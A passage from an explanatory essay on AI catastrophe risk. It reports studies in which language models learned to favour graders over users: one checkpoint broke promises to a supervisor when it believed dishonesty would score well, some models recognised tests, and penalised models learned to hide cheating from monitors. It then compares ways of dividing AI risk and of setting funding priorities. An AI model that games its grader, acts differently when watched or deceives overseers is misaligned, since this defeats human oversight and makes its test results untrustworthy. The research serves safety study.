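The coin experiment tested which goal training had produced in a simple game, and by 2026 researchers were asking the same question about large language models. Language models learn many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do the task as they intended, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. As long as the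 grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that learned the intended task.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward seeking from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The racing boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a coding test, decides that the grader would notice, and writes honest code is seeking reward without hacking it, because its behaviour is what the developers wanted.

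Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, found a way to test whether a model puts its grader's preferences ahead of users' by changing its beliefs about those preferences. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote in the style it had learned its grader preferred, the model put the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

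The documents had to describe two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials that described only one party, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership favoured it too.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents described conflicts among those three instead.

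The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. One copy believed that the grader wanted the task done no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

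| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well. Anyone who tested it under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved its character. It also followed the grader over the leadership, whichever way the two conflicted. A test involving falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

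The gaps are more reliable than the individual percentages. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to the model. But both checkpoints were given the same documents, so differences between the documents can't explain why the later checkpoint responded so much more strongly. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the later checkpoint was simply better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and found that this didn't adequately explain the change.

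Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests showed a similar result. On one measure of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

All the evidence about how the tendency to seek reward grows comes from one training run, on short tasks, without the safety training that a company would add before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. That is evidence against any claim that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward. It is hard to say how strong the evidence is, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method extensively before it worked,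 and they warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the model didn't absorb the documents.

### Traits that spread without a reward

Training can produce a goal that nobody chose, because it reinforces any thinking that tends to accompany right answers. Suppose a grader checks only whether a model's answers are right. At first, 20% of the answers begin with thinking about the grader, and these are right 60% of the time, against 50% for the rest. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often it is right, the odds that an answer begins with such thinking rise by a fifth per round. After ten rounds, about 61% of answers begin this way.

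*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small experiment along these lines, which trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarded only correct answers, and tracked patterns of activity inside the model. Training did not change the network's early layers, so a pattern's response to a given text stayed fixed and only the model's choice of text could change. Patterns that went with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and patterns that went with wrong ones weakened. They levelled off after three to five steps, while the answers kept improving, so the real process stops much sooner than the simple arithmetic suggests. The experiment also tracked only patterns of activity, which are very different from goals.

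*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to develop the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because asking "what does the grader want?" helps on every type of problem, while a specialised trick helps on only one. With enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant in the toy model even if it starts out very rare. If this is right, the usual fix for the coin problem, which is to put the coin in many different places, could make reward-seeking more likely.

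*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced, in the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, the main results of an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The traits carried over to subjects outside the training and held up better when prompts pushed the model to adopt a bad persona. The model also scored higher on other alignment tests. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them or because they had less room to improve. So training can spread good behaviour widely, but a model that had learned to please graders would also score well on most of these tests.

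Punishing bad behaviour has a similar problem, because a model penalised for the cheating a monitor detects may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). The paper's alternative is to direct what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, then delete them after training. This removed even some cheating that the monitor couldn't see, but so far only in small models with simple monitors.

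### What would count as success?

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safe goals because dangerous models have reasons to behave well in tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is only pretending to have safe goals, and that a safe model would pass every test. If a pretender would pass every test too, a perfect record leaves the chance at 10%, however many tests the developers run. If a pretender has a 1% chance of slipping up on each test, a perfect record over 100 tests lowers the chance that the model is pretending to about 4%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely a pretender is to slip up, which probably falls as models become more capable.

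Some models already recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated in a prompt that the grader and the users wanted different things, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and did what the users wanted. Partly to avoid this, they had trained the beliefs into models instead. They aren't sure this method will work on future models, which may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

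A developer who claimed to have met this sub-problem would need to show at least the following:

- The intended goal would be safe even if an AI pursued it with overwhelming power, and outsiders have searched it for loopholes like the lagoon.
- Training produced that goal and not a lookalike. This takes evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. In Claude Opus 4.8, for example, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.
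- The AI behaves the same way when it has different beliefs about who is watching and what they reward.
- The goal survives later changes to the AI, including any that it makes itself.

Passing the third test alone isn't enough. An AI that sincerely wanted to fill the world with chessboards would ignore its grader completely.

Tests are much better at revealing bad goals than at confirming good ones. If a model breaks its promises when it thinks dishonesty will score well, a regulator can conclude that it isn't safe to trust with more power without having a theory of its motives. A law could therefore reasonably treat a failed test as grounds for blocking a system, without treating a pass as proof that its goals are safe.

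## Checking the division for gaps and overlaps

Barrett and Baum derived their three sub-problems from a single scenario, and acknowledged that other AI scenarios might also cause great harm. Even if nobody ever launches a seed AI, no AI comes close to dominating the world, and every AI has safe goals, AI could still contribute to a global catastrophe, for instance by helping a terrorist design a virus. Anyone who wants the three-part division to cover AI catastrophes in general therefore has to test it on other scenarios.

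### A test for coverage

1. Collect routes to catastrophe from several sources, including people who dislike your definition.
2. Write each route as a chain of events, and check that it ends in something your definition counts as a catastrophe.
3. For each sub-problem, ask whether solving it completely, and solving nothing else, would stop the route.
4. Mark every route that fits none of the sub-problems and every route that fits more than one.
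5. For each gap, either change the division or state that the route is out of scope and name someone else who is responsible for it.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of published lists of AI risks, is a convenient place to start collecting risks. Recent incidents and examples from the definition's critics are worth adding, because fashion influences which risks get onto published lists. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger complain of "orphaned" risks that researchers stopped discussing after someone described them, sometimes only because rival groups had quarrelled.

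Overlaps matter more in some divisions than in others. Launch, advantage and goals are successive stages of a takeover, so solving the problem at any stage should prevent the takeover, and it is a good sign if work fits all three. But when a division sorts catastrophes by type and a route belongs to two types, analysts may count it twice, or two teams may each leave it to the other.

A division can also pass the test and still be useless. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which leaves no risk out. The three-part division could pass in a similar way if "launch" meant launching any AI that might contribute to a catastrophe. Preventing launches would then stop every route that involves a working AI, but only because the first sub-problem would include the whole problem. The test below therefore uses Barrett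 and Baum's meaning, the launch of a seed AI.

### A virus designed with AI

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Unlike a virus, nerve gas doesn't spread from person to person. COVID-19's omicron variant infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within about 100 days of its discovery.

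Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, which AI assistants could multiply many times. If each person had a one in 10 million chance of releasing such a pathogen in any year, the yearly risk would be about 0.3% with 30,000 people and about 26% with 3 million.

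The proportional rule probably exaggerates the increase. People who need an AI's help are likely to be less skilled than those who don't, and an AI's advice doesn't provide a laboratory. But the risk could still rise a great deal even if the rule overstates the increase by a factor of ten.

A terrorist could cause a catastrophe using an AI that isn't a seed AI and gains no power. The AI may not have bad goals either, since a model that would never misuse a decisive advantage could still answer questions about smallpox. Barrett and Baum's fault tree includes an adversary only if they make the AI's goals unsafe, as a rogue member of the development team might. It leaves out a terrorist with an obedient AI, who doesn't need to change its goals.

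Training models to refuse dangerous requests helps, and this work reasonably fits under goals. But a user may find a way around the refusals, or steal the model and remove them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for other defences, including security against theft, restricting access to vetted users, monitoring for suspicious requests, and using AI to strengthen society's own protection. None of these clearly fits into the three-part division.

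Work on an AI's goals can even make this route more dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a more obedient AI would also be more helpful to someone planning, for example, a coup. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. A funder who measured progress only by the three sub-problems would count the riskier methods as a success.

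### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI trying to seize it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because neither can function without them. In the US, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

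If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, this dependence on people disappears. Companies that keep employing people lose out to competitors that use AI. Wages fall, so people have less influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

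Disempowerment can be *relative* or, more severely, *absolute*. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have hardly any say over the economy. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control isn't a catastrophe in itself, so only absolute disempowerment would count as one for them. A drafter who rejects that assumption has to cover relative disempowerment too.

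Preventing the launch of a seed AI wouldn't stop this process, because AI could replace most workers without being able to improve itself. Safe goals wouldn't be enough either, since the process could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Containment doesn't cover it because containment is meant to stop an AI from gaining power against people's wishes, and here people hand over power in a long series of sensible business decisions. By the time the AIs together had a decisive advantage, it would be too late for containment to do much. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

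*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe, but one that ends in a sudden collapse. Most accounts of existential risk are *decisive*, meaning that a single sudden event causes the catastrophe. On the *accumulative* account, smaller harms such as manipulation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses gradually weaken institutions and people's trust in them. Eventually some shock, which need not involve AI, causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

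Suppose a serious shock, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis, comes once every ten years on average. Suppose also that 1% of these shocks lead to collapse in a resilient society and 10% in a weakened one. Weakening the society then raises the yearly risk of collapse from 0.1% to 1%, and the risk over 50 years from about 5% to about 40%, though in most years nobody would notice any difference.

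Stopping every takeover would not prevent this, though AIs with better goals might manipulate people less. The route can also fail at the second step of the test. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum. A definition can therefore exclude accumulated harm before the field is divided into sub-problems. A definition that includes accumulated harm must specify which harms are serious enough. Kasirzadeh limits the hypothesis to "critically significant" ones but leaves the thresholds to others.

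In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks neither scenario is likely to happen as described. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, so society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People have often resisted new technologies or changed their course, and it would be odd if they accepted this one quietly. Kulveit and colleagues consider this objection and reply that economic pressure would also influence the states and cultures that people might use to resist. Their reply is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of the scenarios.

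The criticism is a reason to consider both routes less likely, but not to remove them from the list. Jedlička also suggests another route, in which the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict. Such a conflict could do enormous damage before anyone had built a system that needed containing.

### A war over AI

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. The submarine had no radio contact, and its crew didn't know whether a world war had begun. Its captain and political officer both approved the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Their approval would have been enough on any other submarine in those waters, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

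Hendrycks and colleagues tell this story to show how much has depended on luck. They fear that a race between countries would push armies to hand over weapons and cyber operations to AI, so that an accident could escalate before any human could step in as Arkhipov did. Even without bad goals, two systems that followed their orders perfectly could start a war that neither government wanted.

A race could also cause a war before the dangerous AI existed, if a country attacked a rival's data centres to avoid falling behind for good. The three-part division handles this case somewhat better. If everyone knew that nobody could launch a seed AI or gain a decisive advantage, there would be less to fight over. This would have to be common knowledge, because a country that quietly abandoned its project would be just as likely to be attacked. Using force to stop someone else's launch might also start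 a war.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

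Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This makes it more serious than the attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Those attacks weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of the common cipher AES, but affected no system in use.

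Nothing catastrophic has happened, so the test uses the start of a possible route to a catastrophe. Someone could steal the findings, or make the same discovery, and attack banks, hospitals or governments before they have replaced the weak algorithms. Outsiders can't easily judge how bad this could get, because nobody has said which algorithms are affected.

The three sub-problems barely cover this route. The companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models, and the models were doing what their testers wanted. Once the testers have read the answer, keeping the model in a sealed environment doesn't help, and the danger no longer depends on AI, because a thief could use the mathematics without the model.

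Restraint by these two companies wouldn't have removed the danger either. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other countries have laboratories too, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Both companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Switching to newer standards that rely on different mathematics does help, and the companies plan to do this for their own systems by the first half of 2027.

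The switch also counts as containment, because weak cryptography would be very useful to an AI trying to take over. But a funder who valued it only for that would overlook its more immediate benefit, protection against human attackers.

### How the three parts do

| Route | Would it stop if nobody launched a seed AI? | If no AI gained a decisive advantage? | If every AI had safe goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
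| Virus designed with AI | No | No | Not reliably, though refusals help |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No, or not in time | No |
| Accumulated harm | No | No | No, though AIs might manipulate people less |
| War driven by a race | Only a war over who builds one first | Only a war to stop a rival from gaining one | No |
| Weak cryptography | No | No | No |

None of the five cases requires an AI with a decisive advantage or bad goals. They don't show that the division misses most of the risk, because they were chosen for looking hard to fit into it. Someone who thinks takeover is by far the most likely catastrophe can accept every "no" in the table and still use the division for most purposes.

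Barrett and Baum's tree has catch-all boxes for other kinds of seed AI, other ways of making goals safe and other ways for those methods to fail, but these don't close the gaps. They all lie beneath a top event in which a superintelligence takes control, so no box added there could cover a catastrophe that a person causes with a virus.

### Four other ways to divide the problem

Other researchers have divided AI catastrophes by asking different questions about them.

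Hendrycks and colleagues name four sources of danger: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Organisational failures are accidents, like Chernobyl, that happen partly because an institution is careless or ignores warnings.

Shah and colleagues divide risks by what went wrong. In *misuse*, a user tells the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. In a *mistake*, the AI doesn't realise that it will cause harm. For example, it might overload a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. *Structural risks* arise between many people, organisations or AIs, and no single change to one of them would have prevented the harm.

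*Who is responsible?* Critch and Russell ask up to five questions about the AI's creators. Are they a unified group? Did they expect a major impact on society? Did they expect a substantial risk? Did they intend harm? Were they acting for a state? The first "no" determines the type, which is, in order, diffusion of responsibility, an impact bigger than expected, an impact worse than expected, wilful indifference, or criminal weaponisation. Five yeses mean state weaponisation. Every harm therefore gets a type, including harm with no obvious culprit, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. (People were able to reverse the damage.)

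Turchin and Denkenberger divide AI by capability into *narrow* AI, which is good at particular tasks, *young* AI, which is slightly above human level and has to fight for its survival, and *mature* AI, which has taken over the world. They combine these levels with the kind of agent that causes the disaster, such as a careless human, a terrorist, the AI itself, or several agents whose actions interact.

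| Route | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Turchin and Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus designed with AI | Malicious use | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation, or a failure by the company that made the AI | Narrow AI, human terror |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI race | Structural | Diffusion of responsibility | Narrow or young AI, many agents |
| Accumulated harm | Malicious use and AI race | Mostly structural, with some misuse and mistakes | Several types | Mostly narrow AI, several kinds of agent |
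| War driven by a race | AI race | Structural | State weaponisation, or diffusion of responsibility | Any level, many agents |
| Weak cryptography | Malicious use, or organisational failure if the findings leak | Misuse if attackers use a model, otherwise unclear | Depends on who does the harm | Narrow AI used as a tool |

All four divisions cover nearly everything, unlike the three-part division, but their categories overlap. Accumulated harm falls into several categories because its parts have different causes and the danger comes from their combination. If two teams each studied only the parts in their own category, neither would study how those parts add up.

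The virus is hard to place in Critch and Russell's division. They file attacks by criminals under criminal weaponisation, but their classification questions are about the people who created the AI. If a terrorist uses an ordinary company's chatbot, its creators didn't intend any harm. Taken literally, the questions therefore put the attack under wilful indifference if the creators foresaw a substantial risk, and under "worse than expected" if they didn't. This is awkward for keeping statistics, but it might be more useful to a court, since the company can pay damages and the terrorist probably can't.

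A problem can also have a place in a division without anyone working on it. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the scope of their plans because an AI developer alone can do little about them. They also leave out mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones unlikely. They acknowledge these exclusions, and that their types overlap and don't cover everything. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own model, which combines misalignment with misuse. For such cases, they recommend using the defences against both.

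### Choosing a division for the job

The best division depends on the decision someone has to make.

Dividing a risk into stages helps people find places to intervene that they could miss if they only labeled it "malicious use". For the virus, the stages might be getting access to a capable model, designing the virus, making it, releasing it, and its spread. Companies that sell custom DNA can screen orders at the third stage. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on a benchtop machine, which could bypass this screening, so someone needs to work on the machines as well.

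Dividing by source or responsibility is better for deciding who should act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making developers legally liable for damage from their systems to discourage malicious use, and using regulation and international agreements to address an AI race. A legislator can assign these tasks to a court, a regulator and a foreign ministry without knowing exactly how a catastrophe would unfold. This division is less helpful for choosing between measures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that analyses like that of Hendrycks and colleagues are hard to use directly for setting priorities or comparing policies.

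Dividing AI risks by level of capability helps decide which to address first. A weapon that needs only narrow AI deserves attention before one that needs a superintelligence, even if the second would be worse. Turchin and Denkenberger add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, which depends on the people who use it. Working out how to control a superintelligence first would therefore leave the problem of narrow AI unsolved.

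The order of the levels in the classification has held up better than their dates. The dates relied on a survey that gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, whereas OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The levels are also getting harder to apply. The frontier models of 2026 are far too general to count as narrow AI, but they haven't had to fight for survival like the young AI in the classification. A company that planned its safety measures by level would first have to agree on which level its AI had reached.

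### Repairing the three-part division

The easiest repair is for a funder to call the three parts a division of *AI takeover* instead of AI catastrophe. The parts don't change, so the division stays as simple as before. But somebody else then has to deal with the other routes to catastrophe, and the funder should check that somebody is doing so.

Drafters can also make the list open-ended. The general part of Barrett and Baum's definition is already much broader than the three groups that follow it. Adding "including but not limited to" before the groups, or adding a fourth group called "other", would admit most work on misuse. Either change takes only a few words, but people rarely seek out work that a list doesn't name, so the gap is likely to stay unfilled in practice.

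A more ambitious repair keeps three stages but widens each one: somebody builds a dangerous capability, a person or an AI gains the means to cause a catastrophe, and that person or AI uses those means. The virus, the war and the attack on weak cryptography now fit well. Gradual disempowerment still doesn't, because nobody decides to use anything. The wider terms are also vaguer. "The means to cause a catastrophe" describes nuclear weapons as well as superintelligence, so the division would no longer show what is special about AI.

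Critch and Krueger suggest a way to cover slow processes by describing two tiers of danger. The first consists of events in which somebody accidentally or deliberately deploys a misaligned AI that humanity can't stop. The second consists of hazardous social conditions, including unsafe races, economic displacement, and *enfeeblement*, in which people lose abilities because they rely on machines. Adding the second tier to the three-part division would cover gradual disempowerment and most of the war case.

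The tiers overlap by design, because bad social conditions also make the events in the first tier more likely. A programme to calm an AI race would count towards both tiers, which is a problem for anyone who needs to assign each project to exactly one budget.

If the definition is meant to cover every AI catastrophe, the best fix is probably to keep the three parts as they are and put an OR above them. A catastrophe happens if an AI takes over, OR people use AI to cause one, OR AI leads to a major war, OR society declines until it collapses or people lose all influence, OR something else goes wrong. Each route can then have its own stages. The virus example would have the five stages described above, and weak cryptography could share most of them.

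This turns three sub-problems into at least seven, because each of the four other routes adds at least one. The simple formula also no longer gives the total risk, because risks joined by OR don't multiply. Suppose the takeover risk is 12%, as in the earlier example, and each of the other four routes has an independent risk of 2%. The total is about 18.8%. Halving any factor in the takeover formula would lower the total only to about 13.3%, instead of halving it, and preventing every takeover would still leave a risk of almost 8%.

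## Using the division to set priorities

After dividing the problem, a funder still has to decide which part gets the next grant. Made-up probabilities are enough to show how to make that choice and how a funder could get it wrong.

### What an equal grant buys

With the values used earlier (0.8 for launch, 0.3 for a decisive advantage and 0.5 for catastrophe), the risk is 12%. Halving any of the three factors would halve the risk, so the size of a factor is no reason to work on it first.

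Three teams now apply for grants of the same size, and each can lower one factor by 0.1.

| Grant | Calculation | Risk afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing launch | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 10.5% | 1.5 points |
| Containment | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 8% | 4 points |
| Goal safety | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 9.6% | 2.4 points |

Work on containment reduces the risk most, even though containment is the smallest factor, because 0.1 is a third of 0.3 but only an eighth of 0.8. The team working on launch would have to lower its factor by about 0.27 to reduce the risk as much.

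Funders should therefore ask applicants what proportion of a factor they expect to remove. A promise to make a decisive advantage "10% less likely" could mean reducing its probability from 0.3 to 0.2, which leaves an overall risk of 8%, or to 0.27, which leaves 10.8%. If each team could remove a tenth of its own factor, all three grants would leave a risk of 10.8%, and the funder should pick the cheapest. A factor may also be small because people have already done the easy work on it, in which case removing another 0.1 will cost more than removing the last 0.1 did.

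After the first containment grant, a second one with the same effect would again remove 4 points. A goal safety grant would now remove only 1.6 points instead of 2.4, because fewer AIs would gain the power that makes their goals so important. So the formula favours concentrating on one part until progress there gets expensive. The case for spreading the money has to come from elsewhere, such as rising costs or doubts about the numbers. (Comparing the parts one at a time also undervalues work on a shared cause, such as a race, that moves all three factors.)

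### One project or twenty

The formula describes a single project, where several things have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. But there may be many projects, and a catastrophe from any one of them is enough. If each of 20 independent projects has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

Halving the number of projects from 20 to 10 would lower the total risk to about 18%, and so would halving the risk of each project. But a safety team usually works inside one company, and making one of the 20 projects perfectly safe would lower the total only to about 32%.

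The developers who welcome safety researchers are probably not the ones who need them most. Suppose five careful projects each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 15 careless ones each have a 3% chance. The total risk is about 40%. Making the five careful projects perfectly safe would lower it to about 37%, while preventing the 15 careless ones from launching would lower it to about 5%. This is a good argument for limiting how many developers can build advanced systems, or for making safety methods so cheap that careless developers use them too.

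The argument is weaker if the projects aren't independent. If either all 20 share the same flaw or none does, the total risk is 2%, however many projects there are. Developers may also learn from one another. If each project were half as risky as the one before, starting at 2%, the total would stay below 4% however many followed. A funder who expects such learning should pay for whatever speeds it up, such as sharing incident reports. One who fears that today's methods will fail on later systems should worry most about those systems, even if the first one goes well.

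### Add, multiply, or fix the weakest part

In the three-part formula, complete success on any one part is enough. If nobody launches a dangerous system, its goals don't matter. Another division, the *three pillars* model, allows for partial success on several parts to add up. Its pillars are:

- *Technical alignment*, including the ability to tell whether a solution really works.
- *Deployment decisions*, which go well if developers understand the danger and hold back when they should.
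- *Coordination* between everyone who might deploy an advanced system.

The model assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, so it has no pillar for containment. Humanity needs a total of 100 points across the three pillars to survive. The points could be split 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5, though its author thinks that each pillar generally needs at least a minimum. Even an easy technical solution does nothing until the leading developers adopt it.

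In one scenario, a company with a large alignment team has almost finished a safe system when it receives false intelligence that a rival is about to deploy. The company reasons that its own system is more likely to be safe than the rival's, deploys too early, and everyone dies. In another, the US and China make hardly any progress on alignment and can't reach an agreement, but both understand the danger so well that neither deploys anything for 50 years.

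Changing the rule for combining the sub-problems can reverse the advice about which one to fund. In the next table, humanity has 60 points for alignment, 30 for deployment decisions and 5 for coordination, and a grant can add 10 points to any one of them. In the first and last rows, the points are independent chances of success, so 60 points means a 60% chance.

| Rule | Before | Grant to alignment | Grant to decisions | Grant to coordination | Best use of the grant |
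|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one part is enough | 73% | 80% | 77% | 76% | The strongest part |
| Points add up and 100 are needed | 95 points | 105 points | 105 points | 105 points | Whichever is cheapest |
| All three parts are needed | 0.9% | 1.05% | 1.2% | 2.7% | The weakest part |

Under the additive rule, a grant worth only four points would leave the total at 99, below the threshold, and save nobody. Many disagreements about whether a company is doing enough are about where such a threshold lies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

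The three pillars model would probably break down under closer scrutiny, according to its author, mainly because the pillars are so interconnected. The author also questions whether "50% success" on a pillar means anything and whether some pillars matter more than others. These doubts seem right, since nobody knows how to score a treaty, for example. But before asking for any numbers, a funder can ask whether one success would be enough to prevent a catastrophe or whether several are needed together. For a takeover, the answer is probably mixed, because stopping the launch would be enough by itself, but making an AI's goals safe may require several things to all go right.

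### When safety work raises the stakes

Success on one part can make another part easier. The three pillars model gives the example of a foolproof way to read an AI's mind. If it were worth 60 points as technical progress, developers could get another 60 for their deployment decisions with little extra effort, because they could see which systems were unsafe.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would then fall from higher up, and the fall may kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

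Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures raise the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

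It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and sort the possible replies into three kinds. Optimists deny the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that failures will happen but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Holists consider more than the first failure, such as what people might learn from it or the good that AI does before it happens.

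The philosophers give the same answers to all three. Safety always depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, which needs no precision. And even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, a brief lapse with a very powerful system could be catastrophic. They concede that some measures are worth having, such as handholds that make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does.

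A weaker version of the argument holds even for readers who reasonably doubt that a failure on this scale is certain. In a hypothetical case, AI will soon cause an accident that kills 10,000 people unless a safety measure is adopted, and after the accident governments will stop dangerous development for good. With the measure, that accident doesn't happen, but a later one might kill 100 million. If the chance of the later accident is above one in 10,000, the measure leads to more deaths on average than it prevents.

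This result depends on governments learning from the first accident. If they would carry on regardless, the measure saves 10,000 lives and causes no extra deaths. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents. So small failures do have some effect, but slowing one kind of training is far from stopping dangerous development.

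A funder can use the argument without accepting its conclusion by asking which measures resemble the chalk. Work on an AI system's goals can resemble it if that work makes a powerful system reliable enough to sell, and the sales fund a more powerful one. Preventing launches and limiting takeoff are more like persuading the climber to stay at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware, and a move away from certain kinds of safety work as possible consequences.

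### How much confinement?

Confinement can also help with one part of the problem while worsening another, and experts disagree on questions that determine how much confinement is best. Baum and colleagues used the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel to show how someone might decide despite such disputes. They weighted each man's probability for each disputed condition by how convincing they found his argument.

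| Condition | Bostrom (weight) | Goertzel (weight) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 (0.1) | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.7) | 0.55 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 (0.9) | 0.5 (0.1) | 0.905 |

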